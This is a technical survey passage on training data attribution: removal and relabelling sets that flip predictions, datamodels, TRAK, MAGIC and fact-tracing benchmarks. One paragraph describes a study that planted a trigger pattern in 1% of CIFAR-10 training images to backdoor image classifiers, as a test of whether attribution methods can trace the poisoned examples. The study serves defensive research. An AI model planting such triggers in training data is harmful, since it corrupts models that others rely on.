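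The trouble is that similar examples can hide each other's influence, much as one copy of a document hides the effect of deleting the other. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, calculate how large the error can get when a training set contains $c$ identical copies of an example. Deleting all the copies has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of deleting one. Here $h$ is the example's *leverage*, which measures how far its own outcome pulls the model's prediction for it. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, the ratio is 6, where simple addition would give 2. The opposite error also occurs: two examples can each have a large effect alone but a smaller one together.

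A more careful search removes the single most influential example, refits the model, estimates all the effects again and repeats. This method passed every test that Huang and colleagues set, but it was much slower than adding up influence estimates. With 75,000 data points and 50 variables, it took 76 seconds instead of 0.03. Hu and colleagues found that re-estimating after each removal also produced more influential sets for logistic regression and a small neural network.

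But this search can't take back a choice. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show a graph of five points in which the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three, so a search that removes it first can never find that set. For a regression slope $\hat\beta$, they solve the problem exactly. The effect of removing a set $S$ is a fraction,

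$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S} x_i^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the input, after adjustment for any other variables, and $r_i$ is the error of the fitted line at that point. Their algorithm starts from a guess $\eta$ for the value of this fraction and picks the $k$ points with the highest $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$. It then computes the fraction for those points, uses the result as the new $\eta$, and continues until the selection stops changing. The final selection is provably the most influential set of size $k$.

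Logistic regression has no such exact formula, so when Yang and colleagues confirm a flip, they show only that the smallest removal set is no larger than the one they found. It may be much smaller. Text probably produces some hidden influence too, for example when only two training reviews contain a certain rare word.

Retraining once without the examples the search identified can expose a false alarm, but no single run can rule out a set that the search missed. False alarms can be rare. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) applied the method of Broderick and colleagues to nine leaderboards that rank language models by pairwise preferences. In all nine, dropping the preferences the method identified changed which model came first.

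### Disputing a decision through its training data

Yang and colleagues suggest that these sets could also help people contest automated decisions. A person who disagrees with a decision could examine the training examples it depends on and argue that they should not count. In some places the law already gives people a right to contest such decisions, but that right is of little use if they have nothing specific to dispute.

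Yang and colleagues give the example of a film review, "Manages to transcend the sex drugs and show tunes plot into something far richer", which the model wrongly classified as negative. Removing a single negative training review, which called its film a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", would have flipped the prediction. The two reviews share a few words and little else, which Yang and colleagues think may be a reason to overturn the prediction. In another example, the model denied an A to an essay about a brave cyclist, although human graders had given it an A. Removing one training essay, about the mood of a memoir, would have changed the model's grade to an A. They suggest that the student could reasonably argue that an essay on the memoir has no bearing on one about the cyclist.

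The student's argument has two weaknesses. First, a grading model has to learn from essays on other topics, and if the memoir essay deserved its lower grade, it is legitimate evidence of what a lower-graded essay looks like. Second, the search is one-sided, because it picks out only examples that count against the student and ignores those that presumably raised the predicted probability of an A. If the disputed examples were graded correctly, the fact that removing a few of them flips the decision shows only that the decision was close. That may justify review by a human grader, but it does not show that the grade was wrong.

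Yang and colleagues are cautious about the idea. They tested only regularised linear models and point out that an influential example is not necessarily faulty, so somebody still has to judge it. A prediction may also have several removal sets. If a fourth example in the toy case had an effect of −0.04, removing the strongest example and any two of the other three would flip the decision. A developer who had to disclose only one set could choose the one that is hardest to dispute. When training involves randomness, the set may also depend on the random seed. Yang and colleagues have some sympathy for the view that a model should not make decisions that need this kind of appeal.

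They also admit that it is unclear what a small set implies, partly because the search picks the most extreme of a huge number of sets, so even ordinary data will contain some set with a surprisingly large effect. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, offer a test for linear regression. They set aside the suspicious set, divide the remaining data into blocks and find the largest influence in each block. They use these values to estimate how large the maximum would normally be, then test whether the observed influence exceeds it. A student with a removal set of one essay has no comparable test, because the theory does not cover classifiers.

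### Correcting labels instead of removing examples

An objection to a decision is much stronger if the training examples are mislabelled. Yang, Xu and Yu therefore look for the smallest set of examples whose relabelling would flip a decision (*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, 2023). They use the one-pass algorithm, but estimate the effect of switching an example's label rather than removing it.

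In logistic regression, relabelling a training example has a larger estimated effect than removing it. The gradient of the loss on an example with features $x$ and label $y$ (0 or 1) is $(p-y)\,x$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of label 1. Removing the example subtracts this gradient from the total. Switching the label changes the total by $x$ or $-x$, whatever the value of $p$. If the model gives the example's original label a probability of 0.9, removal changes the total by only $0.1x$ or $-0.1x$, so the estimated effect of relabelling is ten times as large.

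Relabelling therefore needs fewer examples, but the forecasts are less reliable. For film reviews with word counts, the search found a set of examples to relabel for every test review, and retraining confirmed the flip for 72%. For essays, it found a set for 77%, and retraining confirmed 40%. Across all tasks, the confirmed share ranged from 39 to 87%. These results contradict the abstract's claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can "always" flip a prediction.

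To test whether the sets reveal labelling mistakes, Yang, Xu and Yu switched the labels of 30% of the training examples and searched for sets that would flip the resulting misclassifications. They compared relabelling with the repeated-pass removal algorithm. The set sizes and shares of wrongly labelled examples below are based on their average counts.

| Task | Removal: average size | Removal: share mislabelled | Relabelling: average size | Relabelling: share mislabelled |
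|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 72.6 | 63% | 34.5 | 34% |
| Film reviews | 3.9 | 46% | 2.1 | 38% |
| Hate speech | 125.2 | 83% | 64.0 | 87% |

Yang, Xu and Yu stress that relabelling leaves fewer examples to check. But for loans, only 34% of those examples had wrong labels, barely more than the 30% expected in a random selection. The factor $p-y$ may explain this. A model tends to fit mislabelled examples badly, which makes $p-y$ large and moves them up the removal ranking, whereas the relabelling ranking doesn't depend on how well the model fits an example.

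Another of their experiments more closely resembles a case of discrimination. They gave 40% of loan applicants an arbitrary "tag X" and relabelled 90% of the creditworthy applicants with the tag as defaulters. When the resulting model misclassified applicants with the tag, on average 60% of the examples in the relabelling sets came from the corrupted group, compared with 23% for misclassified applicants without the tag. An applicant with tag X who inspected such a set would have good grounds to challenge the decision, although the bias in this test was far cruder than most real bias.

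## How much do deep networks' predictions depend on a few training examples?

The searches for removal sets in text classifiers rely on the influence function, which predicts the results of retraining well for logistic regression but often badly for deep networks. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) instead trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of a training set and used the results to work out which training images each prediction depends on.

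### Learning from many networks

Suppose someone trains a network on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and records how well it recognises one test image, such as a photo of a cat. The result varies slightly with the half chosen, and over many repetitions the network tends to do better on this photo when certain training images are present. A *datamodel* is a formula fitted to these results. It takes a list of the training images present and predicts how well a network trained on them would recognise the test image.

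Ilyas and colleagues measured success by the *margin*, the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. Recording only right or wrong would have discarded too much information, because the networks were either all right or all wrong on over 30% of the test images.

The datamodel gives each training image $i$ a weight $\theta_i$ and adds up the weights of the images in the subset $S'$:

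$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i\in S'}\theta_i.$$

To find the weights for a test image, they trained $m$ networks on random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$, recorded the margins $f(S_j)$ and minimised

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(g(S_j)-f(S_j)\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|.$$

The first part is the squared error. The second part penalises weights and pushes those of unimportant images to exactly zero, on the assumption that a prediction does not depend on every training image. The penalty matters because there are 50,000 weights to fit. Using 300,000 networks without the penalty gave worse predictions for new subsets than using 10,000 networks with it.

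The researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight could finish the job in about a week. The same networks are used for every test image, so building a datamodel for each of the 10,000 images takes no more training runs than building one for a single image. Including other subset sizes, they trained more than three million networks on CIFAR-10, which was feasible only because the networks and the photographs are small.

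On new random halves of the training set, the predicted margins correlated at more than 0.99 with the real ones when those were averaged over 100 networks. There is no obvious reason why the effects of separate images should add up this closely in a deep network, and Ilyas and colleagues leave the question open.

The size of the random subsets determines which effects a datamodel can detect. Suppose the training set contains two near-copies of an image, and the margin is 4 if at least one is present and 0 if neither is. Deleting either copy alone changes nothing. In random halves of the training set, the margin is 4 when the first copy is present and averages 2 when it is absent, because the other copy is then present only half the time. Without the penalty, each copy gets a weight of 2, so the datamodel correctly predicts that removing both lowers the margin by 4. With random subsets of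 90%, the other copy is present 90% of the time, so each weight falls to 0.4 and the predicted drop is only 0.8.

Smaller subsets therefore help reveal the influence of groups, but they also cause errors. The datamodel fitted to halves of the training set wrongly predicts a loss of 2 for removing just one copy. Ilyas and colleagues also expect small subsets to obscure the role of individual training images when an unusual test image depends on just a few of them.

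### The search for a removal set

The datamodel guides the search for a small set whose removal flips the prediction:

1. Rank the training images by their weights in the datamodel for the test image.
2. Remove the top 10, train 20 new networks on the rest and average their margins. Do the same for the top 20, 40, 80 and so on, up to 1,280.
3. Interpolate between these averages to estimate how many removals bring the margin to zero.
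4. Add 20% to that number and return that many of the top images.

For example, if the average margin is 1.5 after 80 removals and −0.5 after 160, the line between the two points crosses zero at 140 removals. The search then returns the top 168 images.

Ilyas and colleagues added the extra 20% because of a retraining check. When they removed only the interpolated number of images, the new networks misclassified 67% of the test images on average. Also removing the extra images raised this to 92%.

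They ran the search for 300 random test images. For about half of them, removing about 0.4% of the training set flipped the prediction. The paper gives the number of training images removed as under 200 in its introduction and as 250 or fewer in its results; 0.4% of the 50,000 training images is 200. For a quarter of the test images, removing fewer than 100 training images was enough, and for a fifth, removing fewer than 40, or 0.08% of the training set, was enough.

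The same search found much larger sets when guided by other rankings. Ilyas and colleagues tried influence functions, TracIn and the similarity between the network's internal representations of images. The best of these needed over 600 removals to flip the predictions for a fifth of the test images. The comparison is somewhat unfair to influence functions, which they computed only for the network's last layer. But it shows that a poor ranking makes predictions look more robust than they are. A better ranking than the datamodel's might find even smaller sets.

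Removing a random half of the training images changes few predictions. Networks trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images classified 93.0% of the test images correctly, and networks trained on a random 25,000 classified 89.6% correctly. By contrast, removing 200 images chosen for one particular test image has an even chance of flipping the network's prediction for that image.

Some of this fragility probably comes from CIFAR-10 itself. For about 10% of the test images, most of the annotators who compared them with training images saw the same scene in both, and a prediction that depends on such near-copies may flip when they are removed. The networks also get about 7% of test images wrong even with the full training set. Since Ilyas and colleagues drew their 300 images at random, some of the most fragile fifth may have been misclassified before any training images were removed.

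As with the text classifiers, it takes fewer training examples to flip a prediction by changing their labels than by removing them. For each test image, the researchers found the wrong class that networks scored highest on average and gave that label to the training images with the largest weights. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 training images was enough to flip the prediction. Removal only takes away evidence for the right class, whereas mislabelling also adds evidence for a particular wrong one. A prediction can therefore stay the same after many training examples are removed, yet still be easy to flip by mislabelling.

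All these results describe averages over many training runs. Ilyas and colleagues count a test image as flipped when its average margin falls below zero, but most of the networks may still classify it correctly. For example, margins of 1, 1, 1 and −5 average −0.5, though three of the four networks are right. The results show how fragile a prediction is under a certain training procedure, but not whether a particular network already in use would have answered differently without the 200 images.

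### Removal as a test of attribution methods

Datamodels also gave researchers a way to compare attribution methods. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) argue in *TRAK* that a useful method should predict what happens when the training set changes. Judging whether the top-ranked examples seem relevant is subjective, and similar pictures are not necessarily influential.

Their alternative is the *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS. Researchers draw random subsets of the training set, train a model on each and record its output for a test example. They then predict each output by adding up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the training examples in the subset, and compare the two lists:

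$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\{f(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{m},\;\Bigl\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Bigr\}_{j=1}^{m}\Bigr).$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Suppose the predictions for three subsets are 4, 2 and 0, and the actual margins are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.3. The method ranks the last subset correctly but swaps the other two, so its LDS is 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random scores give about 0. A method's overall score is its average LDS over many test examples, and 100 to 500 trained models are usually enough to estimate it.

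Datamodels do well on this measure, as one would expect, because their weights are fitted to the same kind of data. Park and colleagues treat them as an "oracle" that is accurate but often takes too much computation to use. Their own method, TRAK, treats a network as a linear model of its compressed gradients. It matched datamodels on some tasks with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

The LDS depends only on the order of a method's predictions, so a method whose predictions are all ten times too large can still score 1. Because the subsets are random, a high score is also weak evidence that a method can find the few examples that would flip a prediction. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, add that the LDS cannot evaluate attribution for one specific trained model, because it compares predictions with newly trained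 models and need not involve the original. They also found that attribution scores calculated from untrained networks were still informative.

The *brittleness test* resembles the search for a minimal removal set. For each test example that a model classifies correctly, researchers remove the training examples that an attribution method ranks highest, retrain the model, and check whether the prediction flips. A better method flips more predictions with the same number of removals. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses only test examples that networks trained with five different seeds all classify correctly. It tries up to six removal set sizes for each of 100 test examples and retrains with three seeds each time, which can take 1,800 training runs.

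In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) changed one rule so that a method may remove only training examples of the test example's own class. Some attribution methods are biased towards that class, and removing many cat images, for instance, is an easy way to make a network misclassify a cat. Under the new rule, every method has to remove cats when the test image is a cat, so the test measures how well it chooses among them. The restriction probably excludes few important images, because the largest positive datamodel weights tend to belong to similar images of the same class. But Tailor and colleagues concede that it may amplify the effect of removal.

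Their own method scores a set of training examples by how much less certain a model would be about the test example without them. It picks the examples one at a time and takes account of those it has already picked, so it does not simply add up individual scores. They compared it with earlier methods on three tasks:

- On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it flipped more predictions than any earlier method at every set size.
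- On CIFAR-10 it also came first, but TRAK was very close behind.
- On RTE, where a language model decides whether one sentence follows from another, a modern influence function tended to lead for small removals, and the new method caught up for larger ones.

Another of their experiments shows that a brittleness result may reveal little about where a behaviour came from. They added a small black-and-white pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images as the next class. Networks trained on the altered data misclassified almost any image with the pattern, and the 50 training images responsible for each such mistake were known in advance. The new method's top 50 contained all of them. TRAK, which had nearly matched it in the brittleness test on the same dataset, found 0.9%, no better than random selection, and the influence function found 5.8%. Simply ranking images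 by their similarity inside the network found 98.5%.

### Predicting what one network would have done

Datamodels and the LDS both deal with averages because training is random. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f - f)^2\bigr] = \bigl(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f).$$

Here $f$ is the model's output after training on a given subset, and it varies with the seed. Better attribution can reduce the first part but not the second, which is random variation that no one can predict from the training data.

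They remove the second part by fixing everything except the data, including the starting parameters and the order of the batches. The question is then what one specific training run would have produced without certain examples. This *single-model* version comes closer to what someone wants to know about a deployed model. Averaging the answers over several seeds recovers the usual version.

Like the influence function, MAGIC calculates how the output would change if each training example's weight changed slightly. But it differentiates through the actual training steps, so it does not assume that training has reached a minimum. It works backwards:

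1. Train the model in a way that allows every intermediate state to be restored.
2. Calculate how the output of interest depends on the final parameters.
3. Go back one training step. Calculate how the output depends on the weights of the examples in that batch, and how it depends on the parameters before the step.
4. Repeat until the start of training, then add up each example's contributions.

The earlier model that guesses a number shows why later steps matter. It starts at 0 and uses a step size of 0.1. A step on the 10, with weight $w$, moves the guess to $w$. A second step, on the 1, moves it a tenth of the way towards 1, to $0.9w + 0.1$. The derivative with respect to $w$ is 0.9, which correctly predicts that removing the 10 lowers the final guess from 1 to 0.1. TracIn counts only the step on the 10, so it would put the effect at 1 and leave out the later step that undid a tenth of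 it. If training used the 10 twice, the final guess would contain a $w^2$ term, and the estimate would again be only first-order.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. For a small network on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, while existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were about the right size as well as in the right order. The gap is partly due to the existing methods not being designed to predict the quirks of a single training run. Even so, these are by far the most accurate predictions of retraining described here for deep networks with this much computation.

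MAGIC's accuracy falls as more training data is removed, and was clearly lower at 20%. The tests also removed examples at random. A set chosen to flip a prediction may contain many similar images whose combined effect differs from the sum of their individual effects, so a high LDS does not guarantee that MAGIC would find the smallest set that flips a prediction.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test example, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That is practical for one disputed prediction but hard to do for thousands. MAGIC also requires *smooth* training, in which a small change in the weights of the data changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so developers may have to modify them. A simple workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred training steps as the starting point, but the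 result then leaves out the influence of anything the model learned earlier.

### How stable are the scores?

A small change in the training data could also change attribution scores a great deal, and a ranking of influential examples would then depend partly on the exact dataset used. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, look for guarantees against this. They calculate how far TRAK's scores could move under any data distribution within a certain distance of the real one, and certify the order of two training examples if no such change could reverse it.

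None of the tested pairs could be certified using ordinary distances because of how TRAK compares examples. It describes each one by a list of features derived from gradients and divides by each feature's variance across the training set. Suppose one feature has a variance of 1 and another 0.0001. Shifting an example by 0.01 along the first feature changes its score by 0.01 times the test example's value for that feature. The same shift along the second changes the score by 100 times the test example's value for the second feature. In a standard network, this effect inflated the worst-case bounds more than 10,000-fold.

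Li and colleagues therefore measure distance relative to how much each feature normally varies. A shift of 0.01 then counts as a full standard deviation along the second feature but a hundredth of one along the first. With this measure, the worst-case sensitivity fell by a factor of 76, and they could certify 68.7% of pairs on CIFAR-10.

Both percentages measure how often the bounds could rule out a ranking reversal, not how often rankings really change, so a result of 0% means only that the bounds were too loose. The improvement to 68.7% comes from a new definition of a small change, under which the most damaging shifts no longer count as small. The definition is reasonable, since a shift far outside a feature's normal variation is unlikely to arise by chance. But the analysis keeps the trained network fixed, so it does not cover changes from retraining with another seed.

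The same analysis produces a useful by-product. The quantity that limits how far a score can move is an example's *self-influence*,

$$\text{SI}(z)=\phi(z)^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z),$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the list of features and $Q$ their covariance matrix. This is the leverage of classical statistics, and it is large for examples with unusual features. When Li and colleagues corrupted some of the labels, the fifth of the training set with the highest self-influence contained 94.1% of the corrupted examples. As with TracIn's similar result, this is evidence about cleaning data, not about predicting retraining.

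### Beyond adding up separate effects

Datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC all predict the effect of removing a set of training examples by adding up the effects of its members. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, objects that assuming effects add up limits accuracy, however much computation is used. The error may be small for random removals, but it can be large for the removals people often care about, those of many closely related examples, such as all the work of one artist.

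Gunn's alternative keeps the interactions. Let $w_i$ be 0 if example $i$ is in the training set and 1 if it has gone. The model's output can then be written as a series:

$$f(w) = f(0) + \sum_i a_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} a_{ij} w_i w_j + \dots$$

Additive methods keep only the first sum. For the two near-copies described earlier, the margin is $4 - 4w_1w_2$. The single effects $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both zero, so a method based on small changes around the full dataset predicts that removing both copies will not change the margin. The term for the pair gives the correct drop of 4.

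A million training examples already give a trillion ordered pairs, and storing a term for each pair is hopeless for a large model. To avoid calculating the terms individually, Gunn assigns a random number to every example and multiplies each number by the same variable $z$. The scheme then runs the entire training procedure on polynomials in $z$ instead of ordinary numbers. In the output, the coefficient of $z$ combines the effects of all single examples, the coefficient of $z^2$ combines those of all pairs, and so on. One run mixes all these effects together, but many runs with different random numbers make it possible to recover the total for any chosen set of examples, because the contributions of the others cancel out on average.

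This work takes place before anyone asks a question. The stored results can then predict any output after the removal of any small set of training examples, whereas MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each output. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much computation and storage.

The guarantee depends on an assumption that Gunn calls *stability*. Let $T^{(r)}$ stand for all the coefficients of order $r$, and measure its size by the square root of the sum of their squares. In the simplest version of the assumption, this size must shrink faster than exponentially as $r$ grows:

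$$\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert \le 2^{-\omega(r)},$$

where $\omega(r)$ grows faster than $r$ itself. Interactions among many examples must therefore matter less and less, so that the series can stop after a few terms. Unlike additivity, the assumption allows interactions to exist. Whether large models satisfy it is an empirical question.

The experiments so far are tiny. Gunn trained microgpt, a minimal language model, on a list of names for 1,000 steps, one name at a time, after changing some details to make the training smoother. The coefficients shrank fast enough to satisfy the assumption. Gunn then predicted how well the model would handle the name "max" if training had left out all 18 names that contain an "x". With 500 random runs, predictions that included pairs or triples were more accurate than the purely additive prediction.

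Gunn did not study how the coefficients change with the size of the model or the dataset, which could determine whether the scheme works for more than a few deletions. The amount of computation is also hard to justify at this scale. Anyone interested only in those 18 names could retrain the model once without them, which takes less than a five-hundredth of the computation. The scheme would be worthwhile for a developer who expects a great many questions about the same model, but it requires 500 specially modified training runs and storage for at least as many copies of the model, far more than anyone could manage for a large language model.

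## How is a method for finding the source of a fact tested?

Ilyas and colleagues could check their rankings by retraining because their image classifiers were small. Nobody can retrain a large language model for every fact and every attribution method, so in most tests of fact tracing, researchers instead teach a model facts from sentences they have chosen, then see whether a method can find those sentences.

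### Why there is no answer key

Akyürek and colleagues point out that nobody knows which texts in a pretraining corpus taught a model a given fact. The corpus is huge, and the model may have inferred the fact from a text that doesn't state it. For example, it could infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu. "Knowing" a fact also has to be defined, because a model might give the right answer with a probability of 10%.

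In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test whether a language model learns a fact from the texts that state it. They trained small models from scratch, one on openly licensed text and one on English Wikipedia, each with about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For every fact a model had learned, they removed the sentences that named both halves of it, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland". If one half was fairly rare, they also removed sentences that mentioned it alone. Then they trained again on the remaining text.

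For 601 of the test facts, both halves appeared together at least ten times in the openly licensed text. The original model had learned roughly 113 of these, and the retrained model failed on only 52 of the 113. For Wikipedia, the retrained model failed on 261 of about 660 learned facts. The retrained models therefore still got more than half of the learned facts right without the obvious evidence, probably because some evidence remained in wordings that the search missed. The counts of 52 and 261 are also uncertain, because Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and the retrained models got some facts right that the originals had got wrong.

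### Planting facts in a model

Akyürek and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing facts that the model lacks and teaching them:

1. Put a large number of factual questions to a pretrained model and note which ones it fails.
2. Fine-tune the model on sentences that state the answers.
3. Keep the questions that it failed before and answers correctly now.
4. For each of these, let every method rank the training sentences, and see how high the ones that state the fact come.

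They used mT5-base, a multilingual language model with 580 million parameters. They kept a question only if the right answer was not among the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning but was its top guess afterwards.

The FTRACE-TREX dataset is used for tests on real facts. It is built from TREx, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts with the facts in each sentence marked. Each training example hides one half of a fact, and the model has to fill it in. The questions, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___" (the BBC), come from templates. There are 1.56 million training examples and 31,479 questions, with an average of 83 matching examples per question.

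The benchmark calls these matching examples "true proponents", but the label only means that a sentence states the fact. For the question about Husain, one such sentence says that she took over as word pronouncer on a BBC spelling show. The model may have learned who employs her from that sentence or from somewhere else. mT5 was also pretrained on all of Wikipedia, so it may have already partly learned many of the "new" facts.

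The second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, removes this doubt by using invented facts. It has 5,000 made-up entities, which a program linked at random through 37 relations such as "was born in". mT5 could answer none of the questions before fine-tuning and answered 81% afterwards. Each entity has four names (entity number 4 is "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV") and each relation has two wordings, so a question may share no words with the training sentence that answers it. For example, "997-entity is the writing place of MMMCCC-entity" answers the question "entity-3300 was written in ___".

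### Three ways to rank the sentences

In this test, TracIn compares the gradient of each training example with the gradient of the question and its answer at three checkpoints. Embedding similarity, a simpler method, runs the training example and the question with its answer through the model, averages the internal vectors for each text, and takes the cosine between the two averages.

The third method, BM25, is a standard search formula that doesn't use the model at all. It ranks texts by the words they share with a query, and here the query includes the answer. Apart from a constant that is the same for every text, the score of training text $z$ for query $q$ is

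$$\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N+1}{N_t}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(z,t)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,L(z)/\bar L\right)+f(z,t)}.$$

$N$ is the number of training texts, $N_t$ is the number that contain the word $t$, and $f(z,t)$ is how often $t$ occurs in the text $z$. $L(z)$ is the length of $z$, and $\bar L$ is the average length of the training texts. $k_1$ controls how much repetition matters, and $b$ controls how much length matters.

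The logarithm gives rare words more weight. If 100 of a million texts contain "Husain" and 100,000 contain "works", a match on "Husain" has a weight of 9.2 and a match on "works" has a weight of 2.3. The fraction limits the effect of repetition. In a text of average length, with $k_1$ at 1.5, the fraction is 1 if a word occurs once and 1.43 if it occurs twice, and it never exceeds 2.5.

BM25 can find documents that state a fact, but it cannot identify which of them the model learned from. It would return the same list for a model that had never trained on any of these texts.

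### Scoring a ranking

The main score is the *mean reciprocal rank*. For each question, one finds the rank $r_q$ of the first sentence that states the fact, takes $1/r_q$, and averages over all $Q$ questions:

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\frac{1}{r_q}.$$

If the first correct sentences for three questions have ranks 1, 4 and 10, the score is $(1+0.25+0.1)/3=0.45$. Akyürek and colleagues multiply it by 100. A high score is easier to get when many sentences state the same fact, because the method only has to find one of them.

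TracIn was too slow to rank all 1.56 million examples for each question, so Akyürek and colleagues ranked a much smaller *candidate set*, which still took about 15 minutes per question. The set contained all the examples that state the fact, the 100 best BM25 matches, 100 random examples with the same answer, and 100 other random examples.

Ranking only the candidates makes the scores for TracIn and embedding similarity *upper bounds*. If the first correct sentence comes second among the candidates, it contributes 0.5. Ranking the whole training set could only push it further down, because the rest of the set contains only wrong sentences. BM25's score hardly changes, since the candidates already include its top 100. A method that loses to BM25 on the candidates would therefore also lose on the full set, but one that beats BM25 on the candidates might not do so on the full set.

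### What the first tests found

The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks for facts that mT5 learned in fine-tuning. For real facts, Akyürek and colleagues ran TracIn and embedding similarity on both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, and the table gives the better result.

| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Any example with the same answer | 14.5 | 36.5 |
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
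| TracIn | 62.4 | 100 |
| Embedding similarity | 64.3 | 99.6 |
| TracIn and embedding similarity combined | 67.7 | 100 |

On real facts, BM25, a search formula that ignores the model, beat every method that uses the model, even though the candidate set favoured those methods. On invented facts with varied wording, the order reversed. The right fact appeared in 99.5% of the top ten sentences chosen by TracIn, which uses the model, and in 52% of those chosen by BM25. But a perfect score among a few hundred candidates doesn't guarantee a perfect score among the 3.19 million examples in the full dataset.

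On real facts, TracIn scored 62.4 with checkpoints from pretraining and only 48.6 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, although mT5 learned these facts during fine-tuning. The pretraining checkpoints come from before the model trained on the examples being ranked, so the higher score can't come from tracking how the model learned the facts. TracIn was presumably measuring how similar the texts were.

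These scores are now mainly of historical interest because mT5-base is small and old, but BM25 also beat gradient methods on this dataset with a newer model. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Llama 3.1-8B with 285 of the real facts and 6,708 training examples. BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.85, and the best gradient method had 0.47. *FASTTRACK* (2024) did better than BM25 on FTRACE-TREX, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) more than 80% higher. However, all of these scores measure how well a method finds sentences that state the fact, and removal experiments by Park and colleagues suggest that these are often not the sentences the model depended on.

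### Saturation

Akyürek and colleagues suspect that gradient methods suffer from *saturation*. Once a model predicts an answer confidently, its loss and gradient are both close to zero, which leaves the method little to compare.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show exactly where the signal goes. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The usual loss is $-\log p$. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Differentiating both gives

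$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The two gradients point the same way, but the usual one equals the other multiplied by $1-p$, which is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 50% and 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%. The words that state a fact the model has learned well therefore contribute almost nothing to the usual gradient. Most of it comes from words that remain hard to predict, such as an arbitrary name elsewhere in the document.

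Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. They varied how many documents they used to teach each fact and measured what share of those documents a method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, TRAK found 88%, but with 50 it found only 7%. The score for EK-FAC, an influence function that approximates the Hessian layer by layer, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 stayed close to 100% because every relevant document contained the function's unique name.

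Yu and colleagues then added sentences that had the same format as the test questions and gave the same value, but for a different function. TRAK's score dropped to almost zero. They count these sentences as irrelevant, but one could argue that the sentences do influence the answer, since they train the model to produce that value in exactly that format.

Their remedy is to use the log-odds gradient and to score a document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all of them. In one setting with look-alikes and 50 documents per fact, a plain gradient comparison found 1% of the right documents. The log-odds gradient alone raised this to 35%, the ten-token rule alone to 30%, and the two together to 100%. On a harder task, with invented rules for sorting objects, the same combination found only 31% on average.

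The factor $1-p$ belongs in the influence function because a text that the model already fits well has little effect on the final parameters. Dropping the factor makes the method less an estimate of the effect of a small change in the training data and more a search for the text that contains the fact. However, dropping it also improved the results when Yu and colleagues removed documents and retrained.

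### Gradient length and the choice of layer

A few unusual training examples have very large gradients and can top the ranking for almost any question. Suppose the question's gradient is (1, 0), a relevant sentence has the gradient (2, 0), and an outlier has (10, 30). Their dot products with the question's gradient are 2 and 10, so the outlier ranks higher. Dividing each gradient by its length turns the dot product into a cosine, which is 1 for the relevant sentence and 0.32 for the outlier. Without this normalisation, TracIn's best score on real facts fell by 33 points with the pretraining checkpoints and by about 3 with the fine-tuning checkpoints, though the smaller drop is within the noise.

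As a side effect, normalisation makes a single name count for more in a very short text. Sindlinger and colleagues think this is why 22% of the top-ranked sentences in one of their tests were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

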